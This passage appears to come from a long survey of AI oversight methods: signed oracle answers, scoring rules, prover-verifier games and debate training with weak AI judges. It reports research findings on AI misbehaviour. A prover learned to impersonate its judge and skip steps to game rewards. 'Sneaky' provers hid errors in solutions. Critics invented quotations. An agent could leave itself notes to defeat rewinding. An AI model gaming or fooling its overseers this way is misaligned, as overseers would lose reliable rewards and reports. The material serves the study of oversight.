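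The guarantee fails if the prover keeps any memory outside the saved state. An AI agent that can write to a file or a web page could leave itself a note that the overseer has asked about entry 37, then read the note after being restored. It could then base its new answers on the earlier questions, which rewinding is meant to prevent. Many AI agents need this access for their work, so the overseer would have to cut it off during questioning or restore the outside storage too.

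### Oracles that sign their answers

Neither hash trees nor rewinding helps with the odd-number question, because one verdict can still change the result. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) and *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) independently proposed a remedy that applies to such questions, in which the oracle signs each question together with its answer. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given text and that anyone can check with the matching public key.

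The prover collects the signed answers as it works. It then proves that it has a record whose signatures are all valid, and that the result follows from this record. Checking a signature is an ordinary calculation, so single-prover proofs can cover it, and the overseer doesn't have to ask the oracle anything. The prover would have to forge a signature to change even one of the 10,000 verdicts.

The overseer now has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the key secret. A laboratory could sign its test results, and a physician could sign medical judgments. For a database or an AI model, Chiesa and colleagues suggest trusted hardware that computes each answer and signs it. A signed answer can still be wrong, because the signature only shows where it came from. Both papers also assume that the oracle is a fixed function, which always gives the same answer to the same question.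 People sometimes answer differently, so a prover that can ask a physician the same question five times could keep only the signed answer that supports its claim.

Signatures reduce the number of queries the overseer makes, but not the oracle's work. The lawyer still has to read all 10,000 clauses, because the prover might be able to predict the lawyer's verdicts but can't predict the signatures. Signed answers are therefore a poor way to reduce the need for human judgment. They work better where the prover has to consult the oracle anyway, as with laboratory tests, or where many people want to check the same result.

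Goldwasser and Kalai wanted proofs that users and auditors could check for themselves, and that an AI could update after each step of a long conversation. They found a limit on what is possible without signatures, even for robust computations. If the prover publishes a proof and everyone uses the same fixed rule to choose which oracle answers to check, the prover can apply the rule in advance and lie about the other answers, much as it could if it knew which claims an overseer would audit. They proved that this obstacle exists even for a simple majority vote, if the rule checks only a small share of the answers and the scheme's public settings are much shorter than the input. Their own scheme for robust computations hides the choice of checks in a secret key, so the overseer can use the scheme but the public can't.

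Chiesa and colleagues were mainly concerned with confidential data. Suppose a company says that a secret molecule has passed a set of laboratory tests, and a business partner wants to check this without learning the molecule's structure. Chiesa and colleagues proved that no protocol can do this for every task of this kind, even if the partner is willing to spend longer checking than the tests took.

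The proof considers a dishonest company that picks a molecule at random and acts as though the molecule had passed the test. The partner can expose the lie only by having that molecule tested, which requires knowing its structure. So a partner who is hard to fool will also learn the secret structure when the company is honest. Adding a second AI to debate the claim doesn't change this, but signed test results do, because the company can prove that it holds valid signatures without revealing what they refer to.

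### Paying for accuracy

In *Rational Proofs* (2012), Pablo Azar and Silvio Micali dropped the requirement that the overseer reject false claims. Their overseer accepts whatever the prover says, but sets the payment so that telling the truth earns the prover the most on average. It does this with a *scoring rule*, a formula that pays for a stated probability according to what then happens.

Suppose the prover says that a fraction *p* of the clauses in the contract are unfair. The overseer asks the lawyer about one clause at random, writes *b* = 1 if it is unfair and *b* = 0 if it is fair, and pays

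1 − (b − p)².

If the true fraction is *q*, the average payment is

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

The prover can influence only the last term, which is smallest when p = q. The overseer needs one query per payment, and the prover doesn't have to commit to 10,000 separate answers. The method also covers the odd-number question, since the exact fraction gives the exact number of unfair clauses. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because a dishonest prover can still state a false number, though it earns less by doing so. Azar and Micali showed that one statement from the prover is enough for every problem in the class #P, which contains counting problems such as counting the ways to finish a partly filled Sudoku grid.

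But the prover may earn only slightly less for a wrong count. If its count is off by one clause in 10,000, then p − q is 0.0001 and the average loss is one hundred-millionth of the maximum payment. The prover will estimate instead of counting if the effort it saves is worth more than that loss.

Training would not pick up such a small difference either. Suppose 10% of the clauses are unfair, and a developer compares the exact count with one that is off by a single clause, using the same random clauses for both. The average difference in payment matches the size of the random variation only after about 36 million draws, while reading the whole contract means checking just 10,000 clauses. For an error of ten percentage points, the same calculation gives 36 draws. Scoring rules can therefore teach a prover to estimate a quantity well, but they are a weak incentive when one clause decides the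 answer.

### Which tasks are robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that it is natural to assume robustness when the oracle is a person, since human error makes fragile conclusions unreliable anyway. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer, but leave open how to turn this into a theorem.

Redundancy of this kind protects against random mistakes much better than against a prover that chooses where to lie. Suppose five lawyers assess each of the 10,000 clauses. The prover can still change the verdict on a clause with at most three lies, and one changed verdict reverses the answer to the odd-number question. The overseer would have to check about 63% of the 50,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of three lies.

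Surveys with a clear majority are robust, but the tasks that motivate this research often look less promising. Guan and colleagues give the example of an AI that reads hundreds of pages of company records and says which laws the company has broken. Whether the company broke a particular law may depend on a single email, so a finding that it broke none is as fragile as a claim that a program has no security hole.

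The overseer also has to know ε to decide how many checks to make. In the experiment with digits, the researchers could calculate ε because they had all the classifier's verdicts, but an overseer who had all the verdicts would not need to check anything. For a majority vote, the overseer can avoid this problem by accepting only if the prover's committed answers show a wide margin, much like the sensitivity rule in the debate protocol of Li and colleagues. For more complicated computations, someone has to work out how many wrong answers it takes to change the result. Chen and colleagues leave to future work which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough.

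All the interactive and signed schemes also assume that the overseer can describe the task. The overseer needs a written procedure for choosing which questions to ask the oracle and combining the answers, even if carrying it out would take too much work. Such a procedure exists for checking the 1,000-claim report, since a specialist can compare each claim with the study it cites. But nobody has a procedure for deciding whether a carbon tax is good policy or whether a research plan is promising. Chen and colleagues leave this case open. An AI could write a procedure for such a task, and the overseer could then check with little work that the AI had followed it, but would still have to judge whether it was the right procedure.

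## Can models be trained to give answers that are cheaper to check?

Audits, debates and interactive proofs are meant to reduce the work of checking a claim the prover has already made. A developer can also train the prover to write claims that take less work to check. If the prover laid out the evidence in the 1,000-claim report so well that a full check took twelve minutes instead of two hours, the overseer's $10,000 would cover 500 claims instead of 50. But the same training could teach the prover to make false claims look convincing.

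### The prover-verifier game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, proposed training a prover together with its overseer, a weaker model called the *verifier*. The verifier reads one message from the prover and then answers a yes-or-no question. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting a "yes", even when the correct answer is "no".

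The prover is always trained to make the verifier answer "yes". When "yes" is the right answer, the prover gains by supplying good evidence. When the right answer is "no", it can gain only by misleading the verifier, and the verifier learns from these attempts which messages to ignore. If v is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes", the prover's loss is always −log v. The verifier's loss is −log v when the right answer is "yes" and −log(1 − v) when it is "no".

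Whether this game rewards honesty depends on the order of play. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and in when the players learn what the problem is:

| Order of play | Result at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| The verifier commits before the prover and before anyone sees the problem (two versions) | The verifier's rule is complete and sound |
| Both commit at once, then see the problem | The rule may be complete and sound, but the verifier may also ignore the prover altogether |
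| The prover commits, then the verifier, then both see the problem | The prover's messages contain no information |
| The verifier sees the problem before it commits (four versions) | The verifier can simply adopt the right answer to that problem, so it needs no general rule |

When the prover commits first, it does best by sending messages that reveal nothing, because a confident "no" from the verifier raises the prover's loss more than a confident "yes" lowers it. Suppose half of the right answers are "yes". If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 50% every time, and the prover's average loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If informative messages lead the verifier to give "yes" a probability of 90% on half of the problems and 10% on the other half, the prover's average loss rises to (0.11 + 2.30)/2, or about 1.20.

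A verifier that commits first must expect the prover to exploit any hole in its rule, so its best choice is a rule without holes. An overseer who fixes an audit rate in advance benefits from commitment in a similar way. (Prover-estimator debate needs the opposite order.)

In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a small image contained a red or a blue plus sign. It could see only part of the image, and the prover's message told it where to look. After training, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and searched for the most misleading messages they could find. The verifier trained in the game still rejected almost every false "yes", while one trained with a prover that always helped it rejected none. Both accepted every true "yes", so testing them only with honest provers would not have revealed the difference.

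### School mathematics and the legibility tax

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues used the game to train language models at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. The models were from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. The task was grade-school word problems, which leading models now solve easily.

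For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained one prover only to reach the right answer. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. The researchers then gave solutions from different models to 75 raters, who made 15,983 judgments, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that raters made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily optimised solutions as on less heavily optimised ones.

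The game itself ran in rounds:

1. The verifier trains on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions and learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover trains against this verifier. For each problem, a prompt assigns it one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
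3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models start again from their original weights.

The verifier is therefore trained in each round on the tricks that fooled it in the previous one. Later verifiers were harder to fool, even for new sneaky provers trained separately to attack them. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, none of three kinds of attack succeeded after the first round within 8,000 training steps.

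By the end, raters judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the starting model. But the prover's problem-solving had improved only half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final scores as 60% for the game and 80% for correctness alone. The accuracy lost by training a model to give answers that others can check is called the *legibility tax*.

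The method also depended on the difference in size between the prover and the verifier. With a verifier a tenth of that size, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that badly chosen settings caused either result. If the verifier really can't be too much smaller than the prover, that is bad news for people who have to oversee much stronger provers.

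A verifier can also score well without finding any errors. Under another reward, the helpful and sneaky provers soon adopted different styles, and a very small classifier could identify which prover had written a solution. The verifier could then judge solutions correctly by recognising the style, without learning anything about mathematics.

The game needs ground truth during training, because the developer has to know which solutions are correct to reward either role. School mathematics comes with an answer key. For harder subjects, Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover trained to write clearly where answers are known might also do so where they are not, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test this.

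### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated the legibility tax because the prover had to write its working in a form the verifier could follow, even if another form would have helped it solve the problem. They proposed letting one model work through the problem in any form and training another to rewrite the solution.

Kim and Lee built this system by training a solver only for correctness and then freezing it. A *translator* rewrote each solution for the verifier and was penalized if it changed the answer. A sneaky translator, which was given the correct answer so that it could avoid it, wrote convincing explanations of wrong answers. Kim and Lee proved that in the verifier-first version of this game, the equilibria are exactly the cases in which the translator keeps the solver's answer and the verifier's rule is complete and sound.

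They tested it on 1,024 school mathematics problems, with a Llama 2 model of seven billion parameters as solver and translator and a Qwen2 model of 1.5 billion as verifier:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy barely fell. Part of the difference from the ordinary game may have arisen because the prover in that game had no room to reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee say could have been a main reason for its low score.

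They observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but they ran no study with human raters to measure whether people could judge them more accurately. The experiment therefore shows that a translator can preserve accuracy, but not how much checking it saves.

The translator's reward raises a further doubt, because it favored explanations that were more convincing than the translator's average attempt even when the solver's answer was wrong. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and a faithful translator has to explain wrong answers too. During training, Kim and Lee turned the reward for a convincing explanation into a penalty when the solver's answer was wrong. But they gave a flat penalty of 2 to every explanation that the verifier scored below the average of its group of four, and with groups of that size the penalty for an above-average explanation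 is always smaller.

### Being right on average and being right every time

A model that learns from examples usually learns to be right on average. Suppose a verifier judges 999 out of 1,000 kinds of program perfectly but accepts every faulty program of the remaining kind. If all kinds are equally common, the verifier is wrong at most 0.1% of the time, but a prover that finds the remaining kind can get faulty programs accepted every time.

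Ordinary training reduces the average probability of a wrong verdict across inputs, while soundness requires that probability to be small for every false claim. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) built this difference into the prover-verifier game and let the verifier question the prover over several rounds. They proved that when the players' rewards depend on the worst case, the verifier-first equilibria correspond to valid interactive proofs. They also showed that the result of Anil and colleagues for one-message games relies on narrow limits on the players' strategies. Without those limits, being an equilibrium neither implies nor follows from being a valid proof system.

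Their larger experiment asked whether a Python program met its specification. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o served as the provers and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and both trained over eight rounds. Verifiers that questioned one or two provers were around 11% more accurate than a verifier that trained alone. But part of this advantage came from a weak baseline. When Hammond and Adam-Day changed the training method so that the true label sometimes replaced the verifier's guess, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the accuracy of the others changed little.

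To estimate worst-case performance, Hammond and Adam-Day ran the verifier ten times on each test program and counted the programs it got wrong every time. This number was lower in most of the games than for the verifier alone. But soundness has to hold for every program a prover could write, and no test set can contain them all. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their method does not guarantee safety, and that it trains a powerful prover to mislead a weaker verifier, a skill that could also work on people.

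The alternative is to write the verifier by hand and prove that it is sound. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call a model *self-proving* if it usually gives a correct answer and convinces such a verifier that the answer is correct. In their example, a student's AI model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks and has just answered an exam question. The student can't tell much from the score about whether this particular answer is right, but can check it with a sound verifier, which rejects any wrong answer with high probability, whichever model wrote it.

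The model's own guarantee is still only an average. If the verifier accepts a fraction β of its answers on typical questions and has soundness error s, at least

β − s

of the answers are correct. With β = 90% and s = 1%, that is at least 89%. On an unlucky question the model may fail to convince the verifier, and the student gets no usable answer. This costs completeness, but a wrong answer still has at most a 1% chance of acceptance.

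Amit and colleagues trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove each answer. For 252 and 198 the answer is 18, and a short proof consists of the equation

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

The verifier checks the equation and confirms that 18 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 18, so none can be larger than 18. A wrong answer fails at least one of these checks.

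This kind of training needs no answer key. A developer can reward the model whenever the verifier accepts, because a sound verifier rarely accepts a false answer. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a widely used way of training language models, as an implementation of this idea. But the guarantee depends on the verifier being sound. A set of software tests, for example, is not sound, because a faulty program may pass all of them.

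### Computer-checked proof

Formal mathematics is the extreme case of this approach. Once a prover has written a proof in Lean, a computer can check every step with very little computation, however long the proof is. This includes proofs with a thousand necessary steps, where debate protocols that rely on robust arguments fail.

The computer confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what the paper's readers think it means. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) mentions this gap in its discussion of methods that turn informal proofs into formal ones.

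Small details can make a formal statement differ from the claim it is meant to express. In Lean, if a and b are natural numbers, a − b is 0 whenever b is larger than a, so "a − b is never negative" is a theorem. A statement's assumptions can also contradict each other. If a theorem assumes that a number is both less than 3 and greater than 5, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. In research mathematics, the statement may also depend on a long chain of definitions, and an error in any of them can change its meaning.

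Reading a statement and its definitions is usually much less work than reading the proof. If a specialist could do it in four hours (an invented figure), the check would cost $400, compared with $8,000 for two weeks spent on the whole proof. The saving is smaller when the specialist has to learn new definitions first.

A prover that earns a reward for any proof Lean accepts will gain by choosing an easier statement than the one people wanted proved. The overseer can prevent this by choosing the formal statement before the prover starts. That is practical for a well-known open problem, but not when the prover is supposed to discover what is true, or when it reports partial progress and chooses which part to claim.

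A critic can help here because a mismatch between the formal statement and the intended one can often be shown briefly. The critic can point to a single case, such as a = 3 and b = 5, where the two differ. If the assumptions contradict each other, it can derive the contradiction in Lean, and the computer will check that too. As with security holes, a critic's failure to find a problem doesn't prove that the statement is right.

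Lean also can't check most of the 1,000-claim report. It could check a calculation, but not whether the report describes a study's findings accurately, because that isn't a mathematical question.

### Is an answer that is easier to accept also easier to refute?

For a fixed formal statement, Lean needs no more computation to reject a faulty proof than to accept a valid one. Clear prose helps a reader follow a correct argument, but it doesn't guarantee that a false one is as easy to reject, because a false argument can be just as clear.

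The main human study by Kirchner and colleagues could not settle this, because its raters saw correct and incorrect solutions from the helpful prover, whose errors were honest mistakes. Only a pilot study tested deliberate errors. Its ten raters had a minute per solution, and they judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately as the prover's training went on. They saw the training rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain some of the decline.

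The solutions suggest that it was at least partly real. In one problem, Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. An early sneaky solution followed the right steps but gave five times nine as 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, then correctly calculated the rest to get 75. A reader can spot the first error from the arithmetic alone, but has to go back to the question to find the second.

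Raters' average accuracy can rise even when they accept more incorrect solutions. Suppose they accept 90% of correct solutions and 30% of incorrect ones, so that they are right 80% of the time on an equal mix. Clearer writing might raise these rates to 98% and 34%, and the raters would then be right 82% of the time. A developer therefore needs to measure the two rates separately.

Zhang and colleagues cite a study of fact-checking, a task outside mathematics, in which explanations from language models made people faster but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. They propose that an overseer should count a prover's reply as evidence only if it passes a check with a known chance of exposing a false claim. Under this rule, asking for clarification may be useful, but a good reply does not count as evidence.

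One example is multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers). Instead of redoing the whole calculation, the overseer can test the product by multiplying with a random list of 0s and 1s. Each check catches a wrong product at least half of the time, even if only one entry is wrong, so five checks miss an error at most about 3% of the time. But people make mistakes too, so each extra check gives a true claim another chance to fail. If a person does each check correctly 99% of the time, a correct product passes all five about 95% of the time.

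Few questions come with a check like that. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model, the verifier, questioned another, the prover, about its answers to hard science and general knowledge questions. For some pairs of models, the answers that survived questioning without revision were more accurate than the rest, but for other pairs they were not. The verifier did reject most answers when the prover was told to defend a wrong one. No people took part in these simulations. A better test of whether checkable writing protects people would repeat the school mathematics study with sneaky solutions from every round, shown in random order.

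## Do weak judges give honest rewards in actual training?

Proofs about debate assume that both AIs already debate well, and the prover-verifier experiments mostly took their rewards from an answer key. Developers also need to know what happens when a weak overseer's verdicts are the only source of reward and a stronger model trains against them for a long time. In experiments on this question, the judge is a weaker AI model that never sees the correct answers. The tasks still have known answers, mostly in mathematics, programming and puzzles, so that researchers can count the judge's mistakes.

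### Training with and without a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran such a test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI model supplies the scores. The prover was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The judge itself solved 66.7% of the problems kept out of training. The prover's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

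The researchers compared three sources of reward:

- The judge alone reads the prover's solution and decides whether the final answer is right.
- The judge reads the solution and a short critique, then decides.
- A program compares the final answer with the answer key, which shows roughly the best that training could achieve.

The judge voted eight times on each solution. The prover's reward *r* was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was 1 − *r*. The same model played both roles and learned from both.

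Kenton and colleagues tracked the prover's accuracy, its reward, and how well the judge's verdicts matched the answer key. For the last of these they used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN count the right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, while FP and TN count the wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 75 out of 100 answers are right, and a judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the wrong ones. Its coefficient is 0.73. If the judge later accepts all 75 right answers and 20 of the 25 wrong ones, 80% of its verdicts are still correct, but the coefficient falls to 0.40.

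| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | As training continued |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward rose |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues considered what happened after accuracy peaked more important. Without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so can't tell when to stop training. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, so the timing of the stop mattered less.

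The prover trained against the judge without a critic learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps, and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The prover trained with a critic still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not learn the impersonation trick.

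Tricks like these can also carry over to new problems. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model's ability to convince the judge generalized better than its ability to solve problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could affect the model's behaviour on many others.

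The two-point gain in peak accuracy is modest. The researchers calculate a 99.9% chance that it is real, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. When they added the critic, they also cut the learning rate to a quarter of its previous value to keep training stable, and the prover learned to write solutions from only half of each batch. Some of the delay in reward hacking could therefore come from slower learning, though that wouldn't easily explain the higher peak.

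### Why the critiques had to be short

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced the critic's reward if it went over. They think training on debate without such restrictions will probably teach the players to fool the judge.

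A limit of 150 words leaves little room to explain a subtle error. The limit also doesn't make the critic honest. Under the usual instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely did, because its reward was higher when the judge rejected the solution. Some of its objections identified steps the prover had skipped, but others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

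The researchers also tested whether the critic could do better. They froze the prover and used the answer key to reward the critic for giving correct verdicts, which it learned to do reasonably well. When they rewarded it instead for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. Recognizing a wrong solution was therefore easier to teach here than convincing a weak judge that it was wrong. The judge may have been too erratic to learn from, or it may have changed its verdicts too rarely.

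Simpler remedies did not work. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking than asking it to assess one at a time. Making the prover write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and its performance fell quickly after that peak.

### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The prover fooled this judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the prover answer the critique helped more. With both, the prover became nearly as accurate as it had with the stronger judge and a critic. In early tests with the stronger judge, letting the prover reply had not helped.

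In the debates before the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the prover had misread the question, and it used bold text and capital letters for emphasis. The prover's replies escalated in the same way. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw the reply, and its verdicts were more reliable. This is encouraging for the prover's accuracy, but the debates were still far from the honest play that debate theory aims for.

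In another test, the researchers told the prover to give wrong answers. At first it did, and it sometimes mentioned the instruction in its solution. During training, it learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before, with or without a critic. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. An instruction in a prompt may be much easier to overcome than dishonesty a model has learned.

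### When the critic fools the judge

In a similar experiment at about the same time, the prover's accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to fool the judge with baseless objections, and the judge rejected more and more right answers. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution in the first and condemn it in the second, when the prover could no longer reply.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the choice of task. The other experiment used easier problems, most of which its model, Qwen3-30B, could already solve and judge. To leave room for improvement, the experimenters cut the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (pieces of words), which Kenton and colleagues consider artificial. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, more capable models, and training that adjusts all of a model's weights.

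The word limits may matter as much. In the DeepMind team's early runs, a critic without a limit also came to dominate the game. Both teams gave the critic an incentive to attack every solution, right or wrong, and in the main DeepMind set-up the critic still spoke last. A short limit doesn't remove that incentive, but it reduces the harm.

The prover could improve while the judge got worse because a judge that rejects most right answers can still accept them more often than wrong ones. If it accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, right answers still get four times as much reward on average. The developer gets a better prover, but the judge's rejections are now weak evidence that an answer is wrong. If the critic pushes both acceptance rates to 2%, the rewards no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, so the prover learns nothing from them.

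### Does the critic need training?

Gould and others at the research group Arcadia Alignment used a cheaper substitute for training called best-of-N. They generated many answers and favoured those that the judge scored highest, without changing the model. If there are N answers, ranked from worst to best, and the method keeps the best of *n* random draws, it chooses the answer with rank *k* with probability

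(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n.

For N = 50 and n = 10, the judge's favourite wins 18% of the time. For debates, the same method was first used to favour the most damaging critiques of each solution, and the solution was then scored in light of those critiques.

The experiment used 28 questions in programming, grid puzzles and Lean proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500 per question. A smaller model judged each debate with a single word. On the programming questions, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding critiques reversed this loss of accuracy. Allowing replies to the critiques then raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles, but lowered it on Lean proofs.

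Choosing stronger critiques made almost no difference to average accuracy. It helped on five of the ten programming questions, where the strongest critiques contained a working counterexample and the weaker ones did not. It hurt on a question where even the strongest critic could not compute a counterexample. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while choosing the most damaging critique usually added little. An overseer who can afford ten critiques may therefore do better to average the scores over all ten than to choose the most damaging one.

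This seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiment, where early tests with a critic that did not learn gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. But best-of-N can only choose among answers the model already gives. It can't produce a prover that impersonates the judge in every solution, or one that has learned over a long training run what a fixed critic overlooks. Arcadia Alignment lists this as a limitation and says its results do not settle whether stronger critics are useful. A fixed critic may be enough for choosing among existing answers, but it would probably work poorly against a prover that keeps learning.

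### When a critic improves the judge's verdicts

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that, in 2024, debate helped judges who couldn't see the text under discussion but helped less, or not at all, when judges could see everything. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) extended this work to training, but again hid the text from the judge.

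Elasky and colleagues let the judge see the whole problem and the proposed answer. They tested five pairs of models on programming and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model acted as prover and critic and the weaker one as judge. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer, and nobody trained it to win, so it was more like a second reviewer than an opponent. In the comparison condition, the prover argued for its answer without a critic.

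They measured the judge by *macro-F1*. For right answers, the F1 score is

2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

and macro-F1 averages this with the corresponding score for wrong answers. A judge can't get a high macro-F1 by accepting everything. In the earlier example with 100 answers, the judge's macro-F1 falls from 87% to 61% as it starts accepting wrong answers.

The last two columns of the table show how often the judge worked through the answer for itself, in a sample of cases where its verdict was correct.

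| Prover and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
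| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

For the three pairs that gained, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making it reject noticeably more right ones. This kind of improvement is more useful for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards the habits that produced it.

Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. The two judges that gained nothing tended to repeat what the critic said, and their critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong. Every model in the study was better at checking answers than at producing them, so a critic can be useless even when checking is easier than producing, if the judge checks as well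 as the critic does.

This is a hypothesis, since it rests on only five pairs. Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The three successful pairs were also the most capable. Before relying on a critic, a developer could still run the same test by comparing the critic's verdicts with the judge's on problems with known answers.

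Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. After the critic's first statement, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not it saw the later rounds. But Elasky and colleagues measured verdicts on finished answers and did not test what a model learns from those verdicts. A reply to the critic could matter more once the critic has learned to bluff during training, as one seemed to with DeepMind's weakened judge.

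A weak model can also help without giving a verdict. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model revises it. The developer then keeps the better critiques and trains the stronger model to behave as it did when it had them. The stronger model improved on tests of instruction-following and graduate-level science. The weak model only has to suggest a useful direction for the revision, but misleading critiques can do harm, so someone still has to tell good critiques from bad.

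### How large can the gap become?

A judge that works for today's models may fail for much stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how quickly oversight fails as the gap grows. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has rating G in some game and the model it oversees has rating H, the overseer wins with probability

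1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues had many language models play four games against one another and compared each model's rating in each game with its general ability. They measured general ability using Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at winning. In the game where models hid backdoors (secret harmful functions) in code, greater ability helped the attackers more than the overseers. Stronger attackers produced more working backdoors, but these were no harder to spot.

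They then studied *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps make each step safer, but every step has to succeed, and extra steps help only when the game already favours the overseer. Suppose the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point in the game. If overseer and opponent are evenly matched at equal ability, one step succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps both succeed 6% of the time. If the game instead gives the overseer a 400-point advantage at equal ability, those figures become 50% and 58%.

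For a gap of 400 points in general ability, and the best number of steps, the predicted success rates were:

| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
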